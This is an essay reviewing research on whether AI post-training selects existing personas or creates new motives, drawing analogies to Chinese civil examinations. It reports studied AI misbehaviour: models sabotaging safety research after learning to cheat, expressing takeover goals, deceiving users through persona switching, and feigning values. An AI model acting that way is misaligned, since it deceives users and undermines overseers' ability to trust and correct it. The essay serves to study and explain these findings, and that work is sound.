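In *post-training*, developers change a model's parameters, usually by several methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely.

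On the selection view, post-training is more like examining candidates than tutoring them. A base model might respond to the same request with a careful answer, an insult or a lie, and post-training makes one kind of response dominant. It selects among the behaviours of a single model rather than among separate men, as the examiners did, so pure selection changes how often each behaviour occurs but adds no new ones.

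### How far reward can raise a behaviour

In many forms of reinforcement learning, developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given request, let *p₀*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the reward for that answer, and let *q* be the probabilities after training. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

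average reward under *q* − β × KL(*q*, *p₀*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p₀*(*y*)) over answers drawn from *q*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much a given departure costs. The best possible result is:

*p\**(*y*) = *p₀*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the formula with Lagrange multipliers, but it is shorter to solve it for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the quantity above, which then becomes β log *Z* − β × KL(*q*, *p\**). The first term does not depend on *q*, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when *q* equals *p\**.

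Suppose the starting model produces a behaviour 1% of the time, that behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the behaviour's probability by exp(5), or about 148, which gives 1.48, and leaves the other 0.99 unchanged. The behaviour's new share is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 60%. A behaviour with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero under any reward, because the formula only multiplies the starting probability.

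In the equation that divides the officials' gain into selection and study, the study term here is zero. If *w* is exp(*r*/β) and *z* is 1 for the rare behaviour and 0 for the rest, the selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*), is 0.59, which is the entire rise from 0.01 to 0.60.

| Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
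| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change can look sudden. For any two behaviours *a* and *b*, the formula gives:

log(*p\**(*a*)/*p\**(*b*)) = log(*p₀*(*a*)/*p₀*(*b*)) + (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β

The rare behaviour starts at odds of 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. It therefore becomes more common than all the others combined when β falls below about 0.22, the point at which 1/β exceeds 4.6. Someone who saw the model only before and after training might well conclude that it had learned a new behaviour.

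The formula also preserves the ratio between behaviours that earn the same reward. Suppose 3% of a base model's answers come from an honest character and 1% from a character who acts honestly only because someone is checking. If both give the same answers in training and earn a reward of 1, then with β at 0.2 their shares rise to 65% and 22%, still three to one. A reward that depends only on the answers cannot separate them, just as an examiner marking an anonymous paper could not tell whether the candidate believed what he wrote or was imitating belief well.

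### Why real training need not obey the limit

A language model almost never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, because the last step of its calculation gives every token a positive probability. Li and Liu therefore consider strict impossibility too weak a test. It matters more whether the behaviour ever appears during training. If a model produces an answer once in a million attempts and training samples 10,000 attempts, the answer has only a 1% chance of appearing at all, and training cannot reward an answer that never appears. The formula gives the best result that training could reach, so it can overstate what a training run achieves.

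The calculation can also understate the effect of training. If developers start another round from each newly trained model, the multiplication repeats. After three rounds at β = 0.2, a behaviour that began with a probability of one in a million would reach 77%, provided that training sampled it often enough. Developers can also weaken the penalty or leave it out.

Repetition alone cannot produce an answer that the model has no chance of giving, but training on outside data can make such an answer possible. Supervised fine-tuning can use examples from human experts or a stronger model, which raises the probability of answers that the base model would practically never have given. Li and Liu make a similar point about search programs, which keep promising partial solutions and build on them, and about tools that bring in information the model lacks.

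The formula does not account for generalization. It treats each request separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding some answers about code therefore changes the model's answers about history or medicine. The formula cannot predict how, because that requires a theory of which behaviours go together.

### Training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues propose that behaviours go together when one character would show all of them. On their account, the base model has learned a range of personas, which give it different hypotheses about what the Assistant in the transcript is like. Each training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and reduces the weight of the others. To predict the effect of an example, a developer can ask what sort of person would respond that way.

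As an invented example, suppose the hypotheses start with weights of 90% for a conscientious programmer, 9% for a careless one and 1% for a malicious one, and that these programmers would slip an unrequested security hole into a piece of code 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. One training example containing such a hole would shift the weights to 9%, 43% and 48%. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three programmers were equally likely to comply, the weights would not change.

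Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way has led to wider misbehaviour in some experiments but not in others. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training instructions explicitly asked for cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

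The theory explains these results after the fact, and it might have explained different ones too. Careless programmers write a lot of insecure code. If the careless programmer's chance in the example were also 50%, the malicious hypothesis would rise only to 10%, and the theory would also have fitted a model that became sloppy without becoming hostile. The prediction depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. The effect of asking for the cheating is better evidence, because nearly the same training answers had very different effects depending on what they implied about whoever wrote them.

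After training on archaic bird names, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and in one answer put the number of US states at 38. This result is also hard to explain except as selection among existing behaviours. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Information about the character was enough to produce this behaviour, without any examples of it in training or any reward for it.

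### Borrowed characters

Assistants also do things that developers had no apparent reason to train, which is further evidence for the theory. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These slips make sense if the model builds its Assistant out of human characters.

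Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning themselves, stopping just before it named a secret goal. The model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. It seems very unlikely that any part of post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal probably came from the stories. This is one reason Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. But because they had supplied the premise that there was a secret goal, the result shows what sort of character the model could fill in, and very little about whether it pursued such a goal when nobody had suggested one.

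Researchers have also looked inside models. One method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to a particular concept. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the post-trained version too, which suggests that most concepts carry over. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. They found a feature that was more active in these versions, and turning it up or down increased or reduced the misbehaviour. In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found a line of variation that separates the Assistant from other personas. The same line exists in base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant.

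Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested a related prediction on three small base models and their instruction-trained versions. He wrote 96 short scenes that conveyed an emotion without naming it, such as a kitchen table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly, in both the base and instruction-trained models. Sensitivity to emotion in text therefore doesn't depend on post-training. But a person can recognize grief in a story without feeling any, so this is evidence about what training could build a character from, not about what motivates the model.

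Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in all such evidence. Features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it forms later. If so, the features researchers understand would make training look more like selection than it is.

### What personas may leave out

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain much of what assistants do, but unsure whether personas explain all of it. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, with alien goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask it wears.

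The idea of a router falls between the two. A router is a simple mechanism that post-training adds to decide which persona should respond. Their example has two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose that developers train the model to be knowledgeable in general but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob's denial is honest and Alice is never asked, so the system misleads the user although neither character is dishonest. An investigator who examined only the characters' values would miss the deception.

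One of their own experiments also raises doubts about the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The passage broke off just before the user announced the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same preference appeared across 50 variants, while the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

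A neutral simulation of a user's coin flip should not favour the outcome the Assistant would like. This bias may arise because the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other voices the model produces, or because the model as a whole has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues think the experiment could fit either explanation.

Personas may matter less in future. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled, goal-directed play in chess and Go from a network with no pretraining, and so with no characters to draw on. The more reinforcement learning a language model goes through, the more room it has to develop goal-directed behaviour that doesn't draw on a persona. Some features already seem to exist only in post-trained models, where they often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study these made up less than 1% of features, though even a small share could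 have a large effect on behaviour.

The theory also depends on how broadly we define "persona". *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, restates the theory as the claim that training makes the assistant role more likely but leaves the other roles available. It counts a set of dispositions as a persona only if we can interpret them in psychological terms. This restriction matters because, if any stable pattern of behaviour counted as a persona, no result could show that training had produced anything else.

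### Trait directions from the start of pretraining

If post-training selects among characters, the characters' traits should be present in some form in the base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits in 17 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, which its developers saved and published throughout pretraining. The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

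For each trait, the researchers wrote contrasting descriptions of a man named Alex, such as one who wants to cause suffering and one who wants to prevent it. The model then continued sentences such as one about Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. The researchers kept the continuations that a second model scored as coherent and true to the intended character. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a *persona vector*, a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. To test it, they added some of that direction to a model's activity while it was writing and checked whether the trait became stronger in the text.

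Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They could extract working directions for traits after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions still strengthened the traits in the fully post-trained assistant. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell during preference training, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little.

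The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, or an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the resemblance is weak but real. A direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions also depended on how the researchers asked for the trait. Descriptions, dialogues and stories gave three directions for evil with similarities below 0.5 to one another, although each worked on the other kinds of text. The effects were also modest. At the end of pretraining, the direction from descriptions raised the average evil score on new descriptions by 11 points out of 100.

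A second open model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results with one important exception: evil directions from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Post-training also changes the mix of traits as well as their strength, including in OLMo-3 itself. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how models' answers respond to 57 persona attributes before and after stages of training. If training scaled all these effects equally, a single multiplier would best predict the effects after training. Separate multipliers for different attributes and tasks predicted them better on 45 new questions in six of seven comparisons, most clearly for OLMo-3. A changed mix is still compatible with selection, since examiners can favour some traits over others.

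### Whether an early direction is an early motive

After training on a small part of its text, a model can already use an internal direction that makes its writing crueller. We should expect this of any system that predicts stories, because stories contain cruel people. A novelist who can write a convincing poisoner has some representation of malice, but we do not infer that she wants to poison anyone.

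Adding the direction from outside shows that this kind of internal activity is enough to change the text, but not that the same activity drives the model when nobody adds anything. Without steering, OLMo-3 scored only about 1.5 out of 100 for evil in these tests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the vectors as a summary of how the model represents a trait, not a full account of the mechanism. The early directions are good evidence that this material was available to post-training, but weak evidence that the base model had any motive.

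To find a motive, researchers would need to measure what a model chooses. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. It tested the post-trained model Gemma-3-27B with fifteen persona descriptions and with none. In each condition, it used the model's choices to estimate how much the model preferred each of 500 tasks. Such a set of preferences is more like a motive than a single direction is, because it covers many situations and the options compete with each other.

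By this standard, the coin-toss experiment counts against an early motive, because only the post-trained model showed a general preference for the harmless task. A defender of the selection view could reply that the base model contains many characters with opposite tastes, which cancel out until post-training favours one of them. Researchers could test this by putting a description of a conscientious assistant before the same passage and giving both to the base model. If the coin then favoured the dice problem about as strongly as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the preference would have been available before post-training. If no description had that effect, selection would be a poor explanation of the preference's origin.

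### Elicitation or creation

Li and Liu offer a general criterion for this kind of dispute, though they designed it for capabilities. They define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Post-training is *elicitation* if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and *creation* if it enlarges the set. Knowing which training method was used is not enough to tell which has happened. Reinforcement learning may only amplify an existing habit, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add a new behaviour.

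They distinguish four cases. Some behaviours are already common, and training makes them reliable. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling, so training can make them common. A third group, such as writing a proof or a large program, requires a long series of unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling almost never completes the series, and training can reach these behaviours only with help from search, tools or feedback along the way. The last group is out of reach until the model gets new information. Training elicits existing behaviour in the first two cases and begins to create new behaviour in the third.

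The practical test is to sample the base model many times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. If the base model already succeeds at that rate, a model that solves the problem reliably after training has probably not gained a new ability. The result depends on the number of samples, since a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts is unlikely to appear in a thousand samples but very likely to appear in ten million. Li and Liu accept this and ask people who claim a new capability to specify the mechanism behind it.

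The evidence on capabilities is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve difficult chess puzzles.

The sampling test does not apply directly to motives. A correct proof is correct however the model arrived at it, so one success shows that the model could already produce it. One honest answer does not establish an honest motive, because the model could have given the same answer while imitating a flatterer, a frightened clerk or a fictional saint. A base model trained on human writing will also express nearly any human motive in some text, so if one sample were enough to show that a motive already existed, almost no motive could count as new.

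A better test would look for a consistent pattern of choices. Suppose a base model writes many long stories, each with one character who faces twenty temptations, and the characters choose honestly half the time overall. If each choice were independent, a character would be honest all twenty times in about one story in a million. Another model could have the same overall rate of honesty but write an always-honest character in a tenth of its stories. Only the second model has a consistently honest character for post-training to select.

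A test for internalized honesty would have to include temptations where nobody in the story could discover the dishonesty. Researchers could then compare the character's choices with those of the post-trained model in the same situations. A close match would favour elicitation. If the pattern appeared only after post-training, that would suggest that training had formed it, although there might always be an untried character description that would have produced it without post-training.

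## AI training as the formation of new motives

Before pretraining begins, developers set a language model's parameters to random numbers, and the model produces gibberish. It has no honest or greedy character to select at that point, so training must form every disposition the finished assistant has. People disagree about when this happens. On the selection view, pretraining forms a range of characters and post-training only chooses among them. On the opposing view, post-training also builds dispositions that the base model lacked.

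On the opposing view, post-training is usually a form of socialization because it changes a single model instead of choosing among several. Each training step slightly changes the parameters that produce all of the model's behaviour. This counts as selection only if we treat the model's possible answers as the group, as the selection view does. A developer who trained ten models and released the one with the best test scores would be selecting as the examiners did.

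Changes to a model's parameters do not show that post-training creates motives, because a developer also has to change the parameters to raise an existing character's share of the answers from 1% to 60%. To tell whether a motive is new, we need evidence about which dispositions the model had at each stage and how firmly it held them.

### Whether post-training is a removable filter

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that post-training produces a different model because it updates the same parameters that hold the base model's knowledge and skills. Lin also argues that the base model is not neutral, because its pretraining text carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote and collected it. Many people instead imagine post-training as a thin, removable layer of politeness and refusals over a neutral core. They may be confusing post-training with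 the separate filters that companies put around their models, which the companies can sometimes switch off without retraining.

Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is in the parameters, so it remains when people run the model on their own computers. Independent groups have since removed much of this built-in censorship. Some trained the model further on factual answers to the questions it had refused, and others found and deleted the parameters most associated with censorship. They report that the altered models answer political questions and still reason about as well as before.

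The case supports Lin's point that post-training is more than an external filter. It also gives some support to the view he rejects, since people removed the censorship and left most of the reasoning intact. A trait can be in the parameters and still be easy to remove. Lin calls the censorship substantial but "partly editable".

### The same model trained on different text

The most direct way to test whether training can form a disposition is to train the same model several times on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better text in a stage they call midtraining.

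One version used ordinary text. The researchers removed documents about AI, about 9% of the web text, for another. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, so that they could see whether any effect would generalize. The table gives the share of questions on which each version chose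 the bad action.

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added: AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added: AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, and most of it lasted through post-training, which was identical for all four versions. Between 60% and 80% of the original gap between the first and last versions remained, depending on the instructions the researchers gave the models. (The last column uses an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.) Because the researchers controlled the text, we can say that it caused the difference, which we could not say about a syllabus from any study of officials.

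The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect on the base model. It chose the bad action 51% of the time, which is not evidence of a strong disposition to misbehave, since guessing would give 50%. After post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to target in post-training.

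Another of the researchers' results counts against that suggestion. When they added similar documents only in the final billion tokens of training, the base model chose the bad action 73% of the time. After post-training it still did so 46% of the time, against 35% for the ordinary version under the same instructions. Documents about good behaviour worked about as well when added only in that final stage as when added throughout training (15% against 13%), but less well when added only during midtraining (24%). Earlier training therefore did not always have the most lasting effect. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

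It is less clear that the documents gave the model a motive. A base model continuing a text about an AI system predicts what such a system would do, and its training text had described AI systems making the right choice thousands of times for most of the questions. The held-out questions rule out simple recall, but they cover the same kinds of danger in the same format.

Other results suggest the lesson was narrow. The researchers also tried 5,219 works of fiction rewritten to include an admirable AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These were much less effective than the documents about specific dangers, which is discouraging for the proposal by Marks and colleagues to train models on stories about admirable AI systems. Larger models might learn more from fiction.

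Results from a personality questionnaire support the same conclusion. Among the base models, the version with good examples scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the versions barely differed on general traits such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits, perhaps because it lowered those traits in all the models and left little room for them to differ. Still, a model with a thoroughly different character should have answered differently on some questions unrelated to AI safety.

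### A character from the first document

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model the assistant's character from the beginning of pretraining. They started with a constitution, a list of articles describing the values they wanted. Another model used it to write short first-person reflections, which the researchers inserted into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of these documents were harmful, and the other half were a random sample of harmless ones. To give an invented example, a forum post about forging signatures might be interrupted by a two-sentence reflection objecting to deception and citing the article on honesty. The layout resembles editions of the classics that placed Zhu Xi's commentary between the passages, so that students learned the text and the approved response together.

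The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had reflections throughout pretraining, another had the same reflections only near the end, and two had none. All four then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers in the voice of the desired character.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers that someone has faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The version with early reflections chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the version with late ones. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late version and those without reflections ranked learning and creativity highest.

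The advantage of early reflections was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the amount of pretraining. They may be right, but they tested only two sizes, with one training run for each version, so the trend is uncertain.

Late material worked nearly as well as early material for Tice and colleagues, but much less well for Minder and colleagues. This may be because the documents Tice and colleagues used described situations very close to the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply general values to new cases. If so, late material may be enough to teach a model how to handle a specific situation. This fits another of Minder and colleagues' results, that late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at teaching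 models to resist tricks for extracting harmful answers, a specific skill that the models also practised in post-training.

Early reflections improved the models' choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same voice. The benefit largely disappeared when post-training used the original answers from public datasets. Pretraining had apparently formed a character that the assistant adopted only once post-training selected it. This evidence suggests that training first forms characters and then selects among them, and that each stage depends on the other.

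The researchers also removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The version with early reflections still cited that article, at an average of 21% of its usual rate. The version without reflections never cited it, because nothing in its training had mentioned the article. The assistant was therefore drawing on something it had learned only in pretraining. But citing the article is no better evidence of conviction in a model than citing the *Mencius* was in a licentiate, since any licentiate could do so.

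Attempts to undo the training are more informative. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction that produces refusals, every version stopped refusing harmful requests, but those with early reflections kept their lead on the dilemmas. Refusals therefore behaved rather like the removable layer that Lin says does not exist, while preferences among values were harder to remove. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened these preferences in every version, but the early versions again kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage.

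Experiments by Minder and colleagues do not establish their claim that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". The team tried only one kind of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, on small models and did no reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use on a large scale. They also judged the models' values by the probabilities the models gave to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they can write freely.

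### Training one value at a time

If post-training only strengthened one existing trait, a developer could make a model more honest without changing anything else. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a model is trained to express one value. They had a language model label the values expressed by each answer in four public collections of paired answers. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and trained models to prefer that answer. They used eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, some of them base models and some already post-trained. The data ranged from 637 pairs for violence to about 66,000 for empathy.

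The trained models then wrote essays, poems and other texts about political issues, and the researchers counted how often the target value appeared. They compared training with instructing the model to express the value. The table gives the average across all 15 values for two of the models.

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
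| OLMo-2, post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In the post-trained model, an instruction produced nearly all of the increase in expressed values, and training added little. The model looks more like an official who talks about frugality because his superior asked him to than one who has become frugal. Training mattered more in the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. But the values already appeared in 1.4% of that model's texts before training, so selection alone could explain the increase.

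The researchers also varied β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.01, the share of texts expressing creativity rose from about 10% to 51%. The reweighting formula predicts such an increase, but it does not predict the fall in deception from 9% to 6%. The small number of training examples makes the deception result hard to interpret.

Models trained to express one value usually expressed others too. Those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Some of this overlap may be double counting, because the labels are so close in meaning. Separate tests give better evidence of side effects. Training for any of the 15 values made models more empathetic in tone and more likely to validate what users said. Training for humour made them claim more often to have a body. Models trained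 for honesty, empathy or respect for the law refused harmful requests more often. Those trained for violence or deception refused them less often, and training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did.

Marks and colleagues could explain several of these effects as the choice of a character, since a character who jokes about his day probably has a body. Others are harder to explain this way, because nothing about privacy or justice obviously implies flattering people. The preference data may be responsible, since the answers people prefer often combine several attractive qualities. It is also unclear how much of this the training caused, because Arora and colleagues measured the side effects in models that had both the training and the instruction.

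When Arora and colleagues tried to train deception into post-trained models, the values the models expressed most often were transparency and accountability. They take this as a sign that earlier safety training prevailed, and they are probably right, but a competent deceiver would also talk about transparency. A model may behave well in a test because it holds the value being tested or because good behaviour serves some other end, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

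### A gauge inside the model

Researchers can partly get around this problem by measuring changes inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses trait directions, the same kind that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later traced through pretraining, to track how a model's character shifts during training. In a simple version, researchers give a model the same questions before and after training and record its average internal activity each time. If *v* is the direction for a trait, then:

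shift in the trait = *v* · (activity after − activity before) / |*v*|

The dot product measures how much of the change lies along *v*. If training moves the activity 3 units along the sycophancy direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the total change is 5 units, but the dot product is 3.

Anthropic tested its method on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, mainly for evil, sycophancy and making up facts. Training a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems increased all three. Before training, the researchers could also predict which data would cause such shifts by checking how strongly the data activated each direction. In a large collection of real conversations, this check picked out examples that looked harmless to a language model judge. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the direction for sycophancy.

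Surprisingly, the researchers could prevent the shifts by adding the unwanted direction to the model's activity during training. Their explanation is that the model no longer has to change its own parameters to fit the bad data, because they are supplying the trait from outside. When they stop adding the direction after training, most of the trait disappears too. This is evidence for the selection view, at least for these traits. If an existing direction can replace the change that training would have made, that change would probably have mostly strengthened something the model could already express.

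The gauge cannot rule out new motives, however, because it measures only movement along directions researchers have already found. If training moved the model's activity entirely at right angles to those directions, the gauge would read zero. Researchers could still detect a change by measuring the whole shift, but they would not know what the change was.

Directions can also turn during training, so a gauge taken from one saved copy of a model may measure another inaccurately. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions turned most in early pretraining and then settled. Their earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, so a gauge made from them would register a shift of 10 units along the final direction as only about 3. Their method needs a model that can already write coherent text in character, so it cannot show whether a trait existed in some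 form before that.

### How far the comparison with candidates goes

The comparison between models and examination candidates holds best for scoring, since the mark and the reward both depend only on the answer. It also holds for the use of material learned early. A candidate built his essays from books he had memorized as a boy, and the assistant that Minder and colleagues trained used articles it had learned only in pretraining. But writing the early material does not guarantee control over the outcome. Wang Yangming used the orthodox books to argue against Zhu Xi, and when documents about badly behaved AI systems were spread throughout pretraining, models behaved better after post-training.

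A low mark has a different effect in AI training than in an examination. Suppose ten of 100 candidates are honest and the examiners pass only those ten. The other ninety go home unchanged. If a model gives honest answers 10% of the time and training rewards only those answers, the model itself changes and gives honest answers more often, so filtering and teaching happen in the same step. Failed candidates are one of the best sources of evidence about how studying the classics affected people, but training leaves no group of failed models for researchers to study.

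Repeatedly resitting the examination is a closer match for reinforcement learning. A candidate who failed could study the essays that had passed, change his style and try again. But he got one result every two or three years, often from an examiner in a hurry, and he decided for himself what to change. Training changes a model's parameters in response to scores on thousands of answers or more, whether or not any character the model can produce would endorse the change.

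Candidates also had interests before they began to study. A boy wanted food, his parents' approval and perhaps a large house, so he had reasons to feign belief that did not come from his studies. A network with random parameters has no goals, so if a trained model feigned a value to protect some other goal, training must have given it that goal too. Feigned conformity in an official suggests that study failed to change what he wanted, while in a model it would suggest that training had formed a motive that nobody intended.

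By the time post-training begins, the model can already imitate people with ambitions and fears, so it is no longer blank. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with good tendencies at that point might be less likely to pick up a bad goal and protect it, but they did not test this.

Researchers cannot test a model's sincerity by ending its rewards, as the Qing court in effect did with candidates when it abolished the examinations in 1905. Officials and candidates wanted the salary or the degree, so losing it could change how they behaved. A model's reward is a number that developers use to adjust its parameters. Once training stops, the parameters stay as they are, so the behaviour continues whether or not it reflects anything like a conviction.

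### Experiments no dynasty could run

To learn how the *Mencius* affected Zeng Guofan, a historian would need to compare him with an otherwise identical man who had never read it. Researchers can make this kind of comparison with AI by training the same model on different text. They can also give two models the same text at different points in training, or leave out a single article and see whether the model still uses it. If they save copies along the way, they can examine the model as it was before any stage of training. Historians can't make these comparisons with officials, because families chose which boys to educate and nobody could educate the same boy twice.

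Chinese graduates became the tutors and examiners of the next generation, so orthodoxy could in principle have grown stricter each time. Researchers can test a similar process by passing traits from one AI model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then trained each new model on the previous one's output, starting from the original model every time.

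The traits usually stayed at the same strength or faded. A trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from documents. Growth could also depend on small details. Superstitious optimism increased when the first model learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished within six rounds when the model learned from 26. Where traits did grow, the models' writing often became incoherent, and one optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

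By contrast, traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original. The gains may have compounded. If a trait appears in 10% of a model's answers and the next model copies those answers faithfully, the share stays at 10%. But if each round of preference training triples the odds, the share rises to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. When the researchers restarted from the original model each time, even preference training mostly failed to strengthen the traits.

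The version with restarts is the closer match for China, because each generation of boys also started afresh. It suggests that teaching alone need not have made orthodoxy more extreme. The inference is weak, since Chinese examiners could also change what they rewarded, and boys learned from many people besides their tutors.

None of these studies separated the effect of being scored from the effect of practice. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the real scores and the other with the scores shuffled. Practice would be responsible if both copies became more honest, and the scores would be if only the first did. The equivalent in China would have been to have every candidate study and write as usual, then secretly award the degrees by lot.

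The main obstacle with models is cost. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their versions cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, but the largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger. A company can cheaply add documents near the end of training or try several kinds of post-training on copies of one base model. It is much less likely to repeat all of pretraining to see the effect of changing 1% of the text.
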